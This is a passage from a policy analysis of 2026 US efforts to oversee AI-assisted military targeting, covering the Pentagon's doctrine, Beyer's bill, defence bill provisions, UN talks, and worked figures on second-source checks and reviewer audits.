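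Her office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets or support tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is tiny and some of the projects were at an early stage, but a force that stops monitoring a tool after deployment can't know how often it errs in use.

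The office responsible for the tenets has few people to press for them, having filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 steps in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. Both findings come from a GAO report covered in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

### The 2026 doctrine and the presidential memorandum

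The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported on it in *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, published in The Straits Times. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and predicts a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

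That passage comes from a chapter on the future and authorises nothing by itself. Elsewhere the doctrine cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible for following the law whatever tool they use. It also suggests using AI to corroborate information about a target by comparing data from several platforms. This could work well if the platforms observe the site separately, but if one copied its entry from another, any mistake in that entry would appear in both and the comparison would not reveal it.

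Outsiders can't check how the doctrine balances these points, because the latest public edition dates from 2018. The secrecy is awkward for officials who answer questions about AI by saying that people follow established procedures.

On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI while "maintaining rigorous oversight". It did not specify who would provide that oversight, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). It also gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement.

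The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late July, while the update was still pending, Tan (2026) urged the Pentagon, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, to update its definitions. No new version appears to have been published by early December, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest available. The department may have finished a revision without publishing it, as it did with the doctrine.

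Three weeks after the memorandum, the Pentagon announced tools that would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems to give commanders options. It promised that the tools would not select or strike targets autonomously. They would supply the options commanders choose from, which is the influence in dispute, and the directive on weapons would probably not apply to them.

### The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act

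In July, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed putting human approval into law. The text, Beyer (2026), in *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, applies to any use of force "involving" an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system. The Pentagon would have to:

- identify the commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force
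- require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever forces decide to use one of these systems to kill deliberately
- for five years after enactment, make sure that a commander or operator verifies each target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence"

The bill would exempt missile defence. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reports that Don Beyer, the lead sponsor, said no machine should have the power to decide to kill a person on its own. His bill may not go quite that far. Because of the word "or", oversight without approval would satisfy the second requirement, and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that a person who monitors actions initiated by AI, as the April doctrine foresees, is providing oversight.

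It is also unclear whether the bill would cover a tool that only flags points of interest. The bill does not define an AI-enabled system, and "involving" is a broad word. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer swore in a June lawsuit that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to workflows in Maven that helped deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. After this, it would be hard to argue that the strikes did not involve AI, which makes a broad reading of the bill easier to defend.

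The bill also supports the narrower reading. Its headings refer to weapons, and the second source must verify "any target of such system". A program that sorts images has no targets of its own. An official could say that the commander used a missile for a lethal purpose and used the software only to decide where to look. On balance, the approval and verification rules seem written for weapons, and without a clearer definition it is uncertain whether they cover Captain Hawkins's points of interest.

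### Is the second source independent if AI chose where to look?

Axios describes the verification rule as requiring a non-AI source, but the phrase "not exclusively generated" is weaker. An intelligence summary that a language model drafted and an analyst edited might pass. So might the satellite photograph that the software flagged, since a camera produced it. A database entry written by people would certainly pass, even though an entry of that kind was the error at Minab.

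A source can also be independent even if software led the analyst to it. An intercepted call about a warehouse is just as informative whether a person or a program first picked out the building. Whether the second source could be wrong for the same reason as the flag matters more, as does how the analyst searched for it.

In the worked example, the looser filter produced 180 correct flags and 490 false ones. Suppose a second source supports the flags on 90% of the military sites it covers and wrongly supports those on 10% of the other sites it covers. The table shows the flags that remain after this check, before the reviewer makes any further judgement.

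| Second source | True flags supported | False flags supported | Share of supported flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| One source with unrelated errors | 162 | 49 | 77% |
| One source that shares the filter's weakness and supports half the false flags | 162 | 245 | 40% |
| Up to five unrelated sources, stopping when one agrees | 180 | about 201 | 47% |

The last row shows a danger the bill does not address. An analyst who believes a flag may keep looking until something supports it. Each source has a 10% chance of wrongly supporting a false flag, but the chance that at least one of five will do so is 41%. The remedy is to record the sources that failed to support the flag along with the one that did.

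The filter makes the second source more useful by directing analysts' attention. If analysts applied the same source to all 10,000 sites without a filter, only 16% of the sites it identified as military would actually be military. But verification starts only after a site has become a target, so it cannot find sites the filter missed.

### What the annual defence bill would add

Axios considered the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence policy bill, the most likely vehicle for limits on military AI. The House and Senate versions both contain limits, but the House version applies more directly to the tools in this dispute. Its section 1524 would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. Even if a tool only flags points of interest, as the military says,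 it supports such decisions. The section would leave the Pentagon to write the requirements on traceability, testing and human intervention, and so to decide how strict they are.

The Senate version is more detailed. Its section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, and would require that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". They would have to be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force "by the system", comply with the law and understand the operational context. These requirements fit a drone much better than a list, because a commander can stop a drone in flight, but a list has already had its influence once people have read it.

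Other parts of the Senate text are better suited to decision-support tools. Operators would learn to question and override AI outputs. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would check whether systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

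None of this is law yet. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate failed to open debate on its own version on 14 July and had not returned to it by 17 November, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both versions lapse if Congress does not pass a final bill before 3 January 2027. So does Beyer's bill, which does not appear to have had its own vote. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then lead the committees drafting any new versions.

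### The September hearing, the Red Cross and the UN

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was apparently the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission is a bipartisan House body that investigates but does not write laws. The commission's witnesses included Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Unlike much of the proposed legislation, the hearing notice named decision-support systems separately from autonomous targeting tools.

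The commission also put on record a 2025 submission from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to the UN Secretary-General. The ICRC holds that AI should support, not replace, human judgement in decisions that endanger lives. It has called for bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, but not on decision-support tools, which it accepts could help forces protect civilians if people use them carefully.

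The UN has been less specific about such tools. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, but created no new standard for approving a target. Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the countries in the UN's conventional weapons treaty agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" rules on those weapons by 2028, according to *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter that summarises press reports. The talks concern weapons that can select and kill targets without a human making the final decision. Even a complete ban on those weapons would leave a system like Maven lawful as long as a person approves each strike.

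### Six tests of a meaningful approval

Just Security notes that none of the Senate bills fully defines meaningful human control or gives reviewers the time and independence they need. The failures in earlier wars and the results of experiments suggest six things an inspector could check without waiting for an agreed definition.

| Test | What to look for | Nearest rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
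| Time | Minutes available for each proposal, including those that reviewers reject | The duty to do what is feasible; no proposal sets a minimum |
| Independent evidence | A source that would not fail for the same reason as the flag | The second source in Beyer's bill |
| Known error rates | False flags and misses, measured where forces use the tool | Realistic testing in the Senate defence bill |
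| Freedom to refuse | Refusals carry no penalty and stay in force | Training to question and override outputs in the same bill |
| Recorded rejections | Who refused, why, and what evidence they had opened | Targeting records in the same bill |
| Planted errors | Share of known bad entries that reviewers catch | None |

Average review time is a poor way to test whether staff gave each file enough time, because they may spend an hour on an easy file and a minute on a difficult one. An inspector should look at the shortest reviews and ask what the reviewer could have opened in that time. In a few cases, one minute is enough to see that a site is plainly military.

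A separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would let the defense secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, the system's error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators. A similar comparison would be useful for flagging tools, but it should include the person using the tool, because that person may check less as the tool improves. It should also count what the tool missed.

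Reviewers need more than a "reject" button to be free to refuse a target. Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced, and under that pressure every refusal counts against the reviewer. Staff may also get around a refusal by resubmitting the target. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of approving a bad target, and staff can resubmit it to two more reviewers who don't know its history, the chance that somebody approves it rises to 27%. Recording the reason for a refusal and keeping it in the target's file would prevent this, and would also help the engineers who maintain the filter. Staff could still reopen the case when they had new evidence.

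The most direct way to test human approval is to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them, but small audits can mislead. Reviewers who catch all ten planted errors might still have a true catch rate as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would need to catch 29 out of 29 to show a rate of at least 90%. Auditors should also leave some known military sites off the list of proposed targets, and remove signs of civilian use from some files, to see whether anyone notices what is missing. These tests would be dangerous during real operations unless the system made it impossible to send a planted entry to a weapon.

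### The military's objection: speed and cost

Checks take time that an enemy can use. General Kurilla said at Vanderbilt University that AI gives commanders "decision advantage" by putting vast numbers of data points into a coherent form. If American staff had to spend ten minutes finding a second source to confirm a missile launcher, the launcher might fire or move away. The missile-defence exemption in Beyer's bill would not cover striking the launcher on the ground before it fires, because it applies only to intercepting weapons in use.

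The objection is strong for dynamic targets. Suppose that 90 of 100 proposed strikes are aimed at real launchers and ten are mistakes. A ten-minute check stops eight of the mistakes but lets 18 of the 90 launchers escape. If only lives count, the check is worthwhile when the average mistaken strike would kill more than 2.25 times as many people as the average escaped launcher. The check could easily lose more lives than it saves if a launcher that escapes threatens a crowded base. The law allows for this, because a check may not be feasible if it would let an imminent attack go ahead.

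The objection is much weaker for deliberate targets, such as a factory that will still be there hours later. If a second-source check took half an hour, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours, or about 63 people working one eight-hour day. At Iran's average of 342 targets a day, about 21 people could do it. That is a small number for a large military command, though trained analysts are scarce and may have other urgent work. A rule could therefore require full checks for deliberate targets and let commanders shorten them for dynamic ones if they record why.

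Exempting systems because they must act quickly is also risky. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 would have been exempt from Beyer's bill because it was a missile-defence system. Its crew had about a minute to decide, so a rule requiring a second source might have been unworkable, or it might have led the army to wait to use the battery until its communications equipment arrived.

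Better figures would help settle how much the checks hinder military operations. Beyer's bill would require the Pentagon to report within a year how far the bill's requirements had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. The report would not have to say how many of the prevented strikes would have been mistakes, so Congress would not learn how many people the checks had saved.
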